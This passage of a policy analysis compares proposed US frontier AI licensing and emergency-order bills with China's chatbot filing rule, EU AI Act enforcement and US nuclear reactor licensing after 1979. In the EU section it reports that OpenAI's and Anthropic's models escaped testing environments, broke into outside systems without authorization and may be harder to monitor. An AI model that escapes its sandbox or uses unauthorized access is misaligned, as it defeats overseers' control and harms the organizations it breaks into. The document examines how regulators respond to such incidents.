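The regulator then decides. If it judged the evidence afresh, Heron would need two favorable opinions. Under the earlier assumption that a single judge errs 16% of the time in either direction, the verifier and regulator would both approve a harmful model only 2.5% of the time, but at least one would reject a good model 29% of the time. If the regulator simply accepted the verifier's report, there would be only one independent judgment, and both error rates would return to 16%. Officials with few scientists of their own are likely to accept the report.

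Waiting is the third step, and it can do harm even if the final decision is right. Three months in a queue would use up half of Heron's useful life, though nobody would count the delay as a refusal.

The last step comes after release, when someone discovers the dangerous wording and the regulator needs the power to withdraw the license or impose new conditions. The developer wants to send out a repaired version at once. If the repair counted as a new model, the developer would have to apply again, and the flawed version might stay in use in the meantime. A licensing law would therefore need a fast route for repairs.

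### The same model under an emergency order

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer decides whether to release Heron and publishes a report on its risks by release day. An error is most likely in the developer's decision, because commercial pressure favors release.

Next, somebody has to notice the danger. A "very large" developer must hire a verifier that can see its records at any time and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. To count as very large, a company needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on training but had almost no revenue would not reach the middle tier, which starts at $50 million in revenue. The government would learn of a danger at such a company mostly from incident reports or a call from a rival, as in June.

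The Secretary must then decide whether Heron meets the definition. An attack on a hospital network might meet it, but a steady flow of smaller break-ins might not. Anthropic's main defense of Fable was that other public models could do the same things, and the bill is ambiguous on this point. It covers help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", which favors Anthropic's argument. But its exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Heron), so a Secretary could reply that a rival's chatbot does not count.

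If the Secretary gives notice before issuing a provisional order, the developer may repair the safeguards first and avoid losing any sales. Anthropic made such a repair in June, but only after its models had gone offline. Notice also gives attackers more time. If a mistaken provisional order and a mistaken final order both ran their full length, Heron would be off the market for 135 days, about three-quarters of its useful life, though the hearing should usually prevent that.

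Placing a heavy burden of proof on the Secretary leads to much the same errors as having a regulator biased toward approval, while placing it on a license applicant leads to much the same errors as a bias toward refusal. The emergency order therefore suits cases where harmful models are rare or only moderately harmful, and the license suits cases where a single mistake could do enormous harm. This comparison makes the emergency order look better than it is, because it leaves out any harm Heron does before the Secretary acts.

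For open models, a license is much stronger than an emergency order, because an order could not recover weights already published. The FRONTIER Act counts the release of weights as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would then have to publish a new report but would not need permission. A law could require approval for publishing weights and rely on an emergency power for everything else, but none of the six proposals does this.

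### Private verifiers or government testers

Both designs depend on the quality of the testing. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers will work better than fixed rules because AI changes faster than any law. The government would hold the verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

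The July FRONTIER Act is meant to supply that accountability. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it warned about the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This gives verifiers a strong reason not to miss dangers. The bill has no matching penalty for false alarms, so verifiers might lean toward caution. But developers choose their own verifier and would probably avoid one known for raising alarms, which pushes verifiers toward leniency. The bill requires a congressional watchdog to report every year on the verifiers' independence, which would show which tendency was stronger.

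Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, do not need to win customers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier testing plan, noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warned that a pre-release testing requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity to test. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook.

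Private verification may exist before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### A small office and an 18-month wait

The July FRONTIER Act would give nearly all of the routine work to an Under Secretary, whose office it creates in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for company frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. The office would also handle registrations and incident reports. The bill gives it no budget of its own and no special authority to hire experts, although an earlier draft provided both for CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce, who would also issue emergency orders, would appoint the Under Secretary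 without a Senate vote.

An office this weak could leave the law largely unenforced. If the rules came late, there would be no licensed verifiers, and the Secretary would lack the main source of early warnings. The bill also lets the office raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

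Supporters defended the light design in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying that tying the rules to large investments spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Sanders and Casar's bill carries the opposite risk, because it would make all advanced development wait for a new department to write its rules, and any delay in writing them would stop the whole industry.

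The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay they call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the government's standards would apply from January 2029. With a new generation of models about every six months, three generations would come out before then.

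Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government would have to write standards, recruit evaluators and agree with companies on how the evaluators would work. Rushed standards could also become entrenched, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. But evaluators could begin testing and reporting within months, and the bill's other half, the duty to meet a standard, could start once officials had results to base it on. The AI Risk Evaluation Act takes this approach, with testing after 90 days and a plan for permanent rules after 360.

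Supporters of the strictest bill think even a fast start with weaker powers would not be enough. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments and lets companies choose their own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable, because the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements but would not make the pause depend on them.

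### Where the bills stand

None of the proposals has become law. The AI Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. The FRONTIER Act is before the House. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, but Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. In the outline its sponsors published on November 19, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) described it as a floor that states could build on. The MONITOR Act is two days old. The Ban Superintelligence Act is now H.R. 10538.

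Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a separate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues found that the three bills they compared in December all leave stronger state laws in place, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

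The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. This helps Schiff and Trahan most directly. It also gives more influence to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who in October set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

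Some Democrats want to go further immediately. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause on advanced AI development should top the party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins doubts that moderate Democrats will support the Ban Superintelligence Act.

Trump will still be president and could veto any of these bills. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would almost certainly require many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor. Roll Call reports that in September Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He might accept a bill that gave his Commerce Secretary a clear power to stop models, since his officials have already used export controls to do that. He has less reason to sign one that would make them explain their orders,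 meet deadlines and defend their evidence in court.

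## China's filing rule before release and the European Union's powers after it

China and the European Union already give a central authority power over general-purpose AI. In China, a company has to complete a government filing before it opens a chatbot to the public. In the European Union, a company can release a model without asking permission, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate the model, restrict its sale and fine the developer. The Chinese filing is much closer to a license, although it mainly controls what chatbots say.

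### Who has to file in China

Seven Chinese government departments issued the rules on July 10, 2023, and they took effect on August 15, according to Conventus Law (2023). The most important is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces the rules in English. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Almost any public chatbot meets that description.

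Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the provider of a typical chatbot must make two filings, one for its algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service itself with the provincial office. An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed gets a lighter registration, which local offices handle.

For the service filing, the company tests its training data and its model's answers, or hires someone to do so, then sends a report of the results to the provincial office, which can also put questions to the model. Once the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and the provider must show users the model's name and filing number.

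Unlike New York's disclosure statement, the Chinese filing makes the provider wait for the authority, so for public launches it works as a license.

### What the test measures

In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a test standard, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* carries in translation. Companies use it for their assessments, and officials can use it to judge them. A national standard built on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version sets these minimums:

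| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company writes its own question banks, which must cover a list of 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second is nine kinds of discrimination. The remaining risks are commercial wrongs such as stolen trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The questions that a model must refuse come only from the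 first two groups.

The last row of the table limits unnecessary refusals. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. Few safety rules elsewhere set a numerical limit on such refusals, and the US government apparently set none for Fable's new classifier.

Samples of this size measure refusals fairly well. A model that refuses 93% of the forbidden questions would pass the 95% test by luck about one time in ten, and one that refuses 97% would fail about one time in fifty. Those rates hold only if the sample resembles what users will ask. A company that writes its own questions can prepare for them, and people trying to get around the safeguards will try wordings that aren't in the question bank.

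### What the filing leaves out

The pass marks do not measure dangerous capabilities. The 2024 standard tells companies to pay attention to the risk that people will use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself. It requires no test questions on any of this, so a model could be extremely good at breaking into computer networks and still pass.

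The scoring method would not suit such dangers anyway. A chatbot that gives offensive answers to 5% of provocative questions does limited harm, and officials can demand corrections. But if it gave working instructions for a pathogen in response to 5% of requests, a determined person would need about 20 attempts on average to get them.

The filing requirement also starts late, because the Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing. The draft national standard, in CSET's translation, defines the regulated activity as providing content generation services "to the public". Publishing a model's weights does not provide such a service. Anyone who runs the published model as a public chatbot in China has to file, but people abroad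 can use it without filing.

These gaps make sense given the rules' purpose. Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as aimed at risks from public-facing services, particularly the safety and security of information content. A model that the Chinese public does not use cannot expose them to prohibited opinions.

### How the purpose shapes the errors

The earlier calculation assumed that a regulator tries to estimate V, the value of a release to society, and sometimes gets it wrong. The CAC instead mostly estimates the political and social risk of a service's output. Better tests and more staff would make those estimates more accurate, but would not make the CAC better at stopping a cyberweapon.

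Suppose officials screen for political risk, which is unrelated to how dangerous a model is, and approve 80% of applications. They will approve about 80% of the harmful models and reject about 20% of the good ones. In the earlier example, where five developers decided independently, at least one released a harmful model 58% of the time, and a good model was almost never withheld by all five. An authority that screens for political risk therefore does worse on both counts, even if it applies its own standard without error.

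Some decisions that are correct under the CAC's test would be wrong from the user's point of view. A chatbot that accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would fail, and the public would lose a valuable source of information. The test also benefits users by covering privacy, discrimination and false medical information. But it gives so much weight to politics that the CAC's approval is poor evidence that a model is safe in the sense that matters for frontier licensing.

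### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The number of completed filings has grown quickly. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the early counts, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the count for the end of 2025.

| Date | Services filed in total | Average per month since the previous row |
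|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 30 |

Digital Policy Alert counted 796 filed generative AI services at the end of February 2026, and the CAC announced 72 more for March and April. A later batch of 120 brought the total to 988. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

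These figures show how many services complete the filing process each month, but not how long each one waits. The CAC publishes no processing times and no list of failed or abandoned applications. Ernie Bot gives a rough idea of the wait. Baidu demonstrated it in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Most of those five and a half months passed before the Measures applied, so the gap probably overstates how long filing delays a release.

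The missing list matters more than the missing times, because without it outsiders cannot even count the refusals.

### What the European Commission can do

Unlike China's filing rule, the EU's AI Act lets developers decide when to release a model. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models must notify it when they know they are developing one, and must then assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the New York and Illinois laws. Notifying the Commission does not start a waiting period.

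The European Union's list of risks is also nearly the reverse of China's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

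*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), from July, sets out how the European Commission may use some of these powers. Officials can ask for the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including its weights and source code. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. Outside experts may run the evaluation, but the Commission must look at their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

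The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Commission can therefore stop a model before release if it learns of the danger early enough, but the release goes ahead if nobody acts.

This power requires an apparent breach, whereas the June directive against Anthropic did not accuse the company of breaking any rule. The requirement may be a weak limit in practice, because developers' duties include reducing systemic risks, and officials could argue that releasing a dangerous model is a breach. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

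### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began by requesting information. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent the first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests went to more than 30 companies, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

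The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern the summer's escapes. OpenAI disclosed in July that its escaped models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

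*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

The investigation may fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, neither the EU's authority nor China's could act on a model that does damage before its release. A US license to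 release models would leave the same gap, unlike a license to train them.

### Why Brussels is slow

More than four months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and the Commission has not yet opened a case. The US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within a day of Amazon's warning. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission's powers began after the escapes and there was no new release to stop. The Commission also needs time to gather evidence and hear the company.

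The EU AI Office is small for its job. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists, including Bengio and Anderljung, advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks.

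Pour Demain and two other groups warned in an open letter that the EU's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to check those claims itself, for example on computing power and test results. Until it can, the Commission may learn of a dangerous model only after its release, and from the company that made it.

Virkkunen has said that AI companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Act, the company decides whether its system is too dangerous to release unless officials intervene.

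### How far this applies to a US agency

China has completed nearly 1,000 filings, which shows that a government can check models before launch on a large scale without stopping an industry from growing. A US agency could handle the number of applications too. Five frontier developers that each released a new model every six months would send it about ten a year, fewer than China completes in an average fortnight. But Chinese officials grade answers to questions whose acceptable answers they already know. A US agency would have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is a research problem, so ten such judgments could be harder than a thousand filings.

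The strength of Chinese AI companies is weak evidence that a US license would be harmless, because China's filing rule leaves them free to train models, use them internally and publish the weights abroad. Some American proposals would require approval for all three.

China's example supports the fear that officials will use control over releases to control speech. The Center for American Progress worried about secret demands on what models may say, and China makes such demands openly in its rules. Unlike the CAC, a US agency would face the First Amendment and independent courts. An agency built around CAISI would also probably start with people who test software and biological risks, whereas the CAC was already policing the internet when it took charge of chatbots. The legal protections are weaker if officials make private requests, as they did with GPT-5.6, because a court then has nothing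 to review.

No one can yet measure the European Commission's error rate, because it has neither blocked a model nor publicly cleared one. Once it does, its mistakes will have different consequences from an American regulator's. People elsewhere can still use a model that the Commission wrongly blocks, and another government may act against one that it wrongly leaves on the market. Most leading developers are American, so a US refusal could keep a model from the whole world, and many countries that cannot test models themselves would in practice rely on a US approval.

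## US nuclear reactor licensing after 1979

Companies need the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. The NRC took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for a time and tightened its rules, and it approved no new power reactors for construction from 1980 until 2012.

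Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the NRC's rules alone do not explain the halt in nuclear power's growth. The rules did make many half-built plants much more expensive.

### How a reactor gets its license

The NRC traditionally licensed reactors in two steps, a construction permit and then an operating license. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98% of operating US plants were licensed this way.

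According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a utility seeking a construction permit submits a safety analysis report covering the proposed design, the site and how various hypothetical accidents would unfold. NRC staff check the report against the regulations, considering matters such as earthquakes, the nearby population and emergency plans. They also assess the plant's environmental impact, and an independent committee of experts gives advice. A three-member board then holds a legally required public hearing, in which opponents can apply to take part as full parties.

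Later the utility applies for an operating license and submits the final design. The NRC reviews the plant again, but this time it holds a hearing only if somebody with an interest requests one.

These steps correspond roughly to a license to train an AI model and a license to release it. A serious weakness of the arrangement was that a utility could spend billions of dollars before learning whether it could switch the plant on. Some companies started building with as little as 10% of the design complete, according to an essay on the industry's decline by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey.

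In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined license, which authorizes construction and, on certain conditions, operation. The license lists the inspections and tests the builder must carry out and the results that count as passing. Before the plant loads fuel, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not achieved or will not achieve those results. A company can also get a site approved before choosing a reactor, or get a standard design certified for 15 years. Nobody can reopen the issues settled at those stages when a utility later applies to build.

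### The accident and the rules that followed

The Three Mile Island accident began when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments did not make this clear, so the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, according to the NRC's history. About 144,000 people evacuated. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

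Regulators and the industry had mostly worried about large pipes breaking. Similar small malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC set up an office to do this afterwards.

The NRC resumed issuing licenses for fuel loading and low-power testing in February 1980 and issued the next full-power license that August, 17 months after the Three Mile Island accident. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

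The new rules lasted much longer than the pause in licensing. The NRC required better operator training, control room reviews, at least two resident inspectors at every site, and a tested evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) notes that Congress and the commission wanted the agency to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones.

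Many of the new rules also applied to plants still under construction. Changing a design on paper is fairly cheap, but once workers have poured the concrete and run the pipes and cables, a new requirement can mean tearing out finished work, waiting for revised drawings and repeating inspections. Meanwhile, interest accumulates on the money already spent.

### Orders, permits and cancellations

The table is based on figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. An order is a utility's purchase of a reactor, which normally comes before the construction permit.

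| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1971 | 116 | 0 | 64 | 14 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
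| 1983–1989 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 37 |
| 1990–2003 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. They had canceled 53 reactors before 1979, 43% of all cancellations in the record. Koomey adds that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident therefore cannot explain why orders fell, though it may help explain why they never recovered.

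The permits also complicate the idea that the NRC blocked the industry. Regulators issued 177 construction permits, but only 132 reactors received full-power licenses, and construction of three more had stopped indefinitely. Utilities must therefore have abandoned roughly 42 of the 124 canceled reactors after the government had approved their construction. An NRC list of canceled plants includes several of these, such as Duke Power's three Cherokee reactors in South Carolina.

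Still, a regulator can stop a project without refusing it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, some applicants never apply, and a utility that expected ten years of changing rules would likewise have had good reason not to order a reactor. The costs are therefore better evidence of licensing's effect than the refusals.

### The evidence that regulation raised costs

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus published the best-known cost study in 2016. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The study compared "overnight costs", or what each plant would have cost if built overnight, with no interest.

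US reactors that were under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and entered service later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. A chart in Roger Pielke's AEI essay *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows construction times peaking at roughly 13 to 17 years and costs at nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. French costs rose much less.

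Nordhaus argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that US reactor construction costs jumped twice, each time after a major rule change. The first jump followed the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* court decision, which made reactor licensing subject to a new environmental law. Reactors completed after the resulting rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The second followed the hundreds of new requirements introduced after Three Mile Island. Pielke likewise attributes more of the increase after 1979 to the NRC's power to require changes during construction than to any other regulatory tool.

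The figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of the accident, because projects that were slow for other reasons count among the later reactors. Suppose two utilities began similar reactors in 1972, and one finished in 1978 while the other, badly managed, was still building in 1979. The second would be in the later group even if the NRC had changed nothing. Costs were also already rising. The Cato Institute reports a 190% increase among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onward and finished before the accident.

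Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticized the study on other grounds. They objected that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of a project that takes a decade, that the data were not public, and that the figures for South Korea, the one country where costs clearly fell in the modern era, came unaudited from its own utility. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online. Koomey and colleagues agreed that the accident raised costs through stricter rules and longer construction. Their point about interest strengthens part of the case against the NRC, because every delay the agency caused cost more than the overnight figures show.

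*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate the causes of rising construction costs. It finds that later plants of all four major US designs cost more than earlier plants of the same design, whereas most manufactured goods become cheaper as more are built. It also divides the cost of a typical plant into 61 accounts and attributes 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings.

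They also calculated how much each change in materials, dimensions and labor added to the cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and quality checks interfering with work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, and most of the rest came from falling productivity that regulation didn't directly cause. In a survey at six plants, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for about a quarter of the wasted time.

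These shares are rough, since the direct cost of the containment was only 3% or 4% of a plant's total, and some of the redesign was for safety. But the speed at which workers installed steel and concrete fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, which is strong evidence of the accident's effect. Over the whole period, that speed fell five to six times faster than in the construction industry in general.

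### Demand, interest rates and management

Electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but Koomey found that this margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Many utilities already had more power plants than they needed, and a reactor was the slowest and most expensive way to add capacity.

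Interest rates peaked at about 20% around the time of the accident. High rates hurt all construction, but reactors most, because a utility has to borrow billions of dollars years before it can sell any electricity. A 1978 federal law also opened the power market to independent producers, which made it harder for utilities to charge customers for costly mistakes.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected the reasons utilities gave for canceling 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. Most utilities gave more than one reason.

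| Reason the utility gave | Reactors canceled, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty in raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, never as the only reason |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities had some incentive to blame outsiders, since they could usually recover from customers only the costs that a state commission considered prudent. Yet they did not name regulation as the sole reason for any cancellation. The agency agreed that regulation alone was not enough to cause cancellations but stressed that delays and extra costs made the other problems worse. A utility with falling demand might have finished a reactor that took six years but abandoned one that would have taken twelve.

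Comparing reactors with other power plants suggests a similar conclusion. Utilities canceled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same years, although slower demand and high interest rates affected those too. Nuclear power was more vulnerable partly because reactors were expensive and slow to build, and partly because regulation increased both their cost and their construction time.

The order figures count against Nordhaus's argument that rules were also the main problem before 1979. Utilities placed a record 80 orders in the two years after the *Calvert Cliffs* decision, and ordering nearly stopped only after the oil shock. Utilities may have been slow to notice the rising costs, but the timing fits slower demand growth better.

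Management also mattered. Florida's St. Lucie 2 was under construction at the time of the accident, yet it took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Other projects under the same NRC took more than twice as long. By contrast, a public utility group in Washington State indefinitely stopped work on a reactor that was 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1984 that "no electric utility would seriously consider" a new reactor.

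The NRC also did not decide alone whether a plant could operate. States could refuse to certify a plant, courts could send a decision back, and evacuation planning for the ten miles around a plant depended on cooperation from local officials. The NRC gave the Shoreham plant on Long Island a full-power license in April 1989, but New York State opposed the plant and would not cooperate with evacuation planning. The owner shut the reactor down two months later and never restarted it. These separate vetoes are another example of the reversed curse described by Bostrom and colleagues.

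On this evidence, the NRC raised the cost of reactors already under construction, probably by a large amount, and so contributed to perhaps a third of the cancellations, but it did not cause the collapse in orders. It is much harder to tell whether utilities would have ordered reactors again in the late 1980s under lighter rules. Because of surplus capacity, they would probably have ordered few before the 1990s anyway.

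### What happened when the NRC approved new reactors

The NRC issued its first combined licenses in February 2012, for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners had applied in March 2008, so the review took almost four years. Construction then took more than a decade, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. By 2020 the estimated cost had reached $25 billion, almost twice the original $14 billion, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues, and it later rose further. Workers at Vogtle and at a sister project in South Carolina placed concrete at between an eighth and a thirteenth of the speed assumed in industry estimates.

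The NRC bears some responsibility for this. The builders chose Westinghouse's AP1000 design, which the commission had certified in 2006, but Westinghouse revised it and the commission did not approve the amended version until December 2011. The combined license also made it difficult to change details once construction began. But the project went badly mainly because of poor planning, inexperienced suppliers and Westinghouse's bankruptcy, even though the standard design and single license were meant to remove the uncertainty of the 1970s.

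Other companies received licenses but did not finish their reactors. The NRC granted combined licenses for the Fermi, Levy, South Texas, Summer and Lee sites, and in 2017 for North Anna in Virginia. The owners of the Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and the others never started major construction. In *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011), Davis identified high construction costs as a central obstacle to a revival. The NRC had removed the legal barrier, but natural gas was cheap and the first new projects had frightened investors.

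China has built reactors much more cheaply. Pielke cites estimates of about $5,180 per kilowatt for the Daya Bay plant, begun in 1987 with imported French technology, and about $1,300 for recent Chinese-designed reactors. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, suggest that stronger regulation and domestic supply chains could bring costs down elsewhere. China's example shows that a country can license reactors and still build them affordably, but it does not isolate the effect of regulation, because China also has state-owned utilities and steady construction.

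### What the stall cost and what it bought

Utilities that did not build reactors mostly burned more coal and gas, which cause deadly air pollution. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that continued nuclear growth could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions in the United States.

That estimate almost certainly overstates the NRC's effect. Coal plants emit about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 55 billion tons corresponds to about 14 times the electricity the country generated in 2003. Poberejsky and Gex start from an old goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities ordered only 259, and orders had collapsed before the accident.

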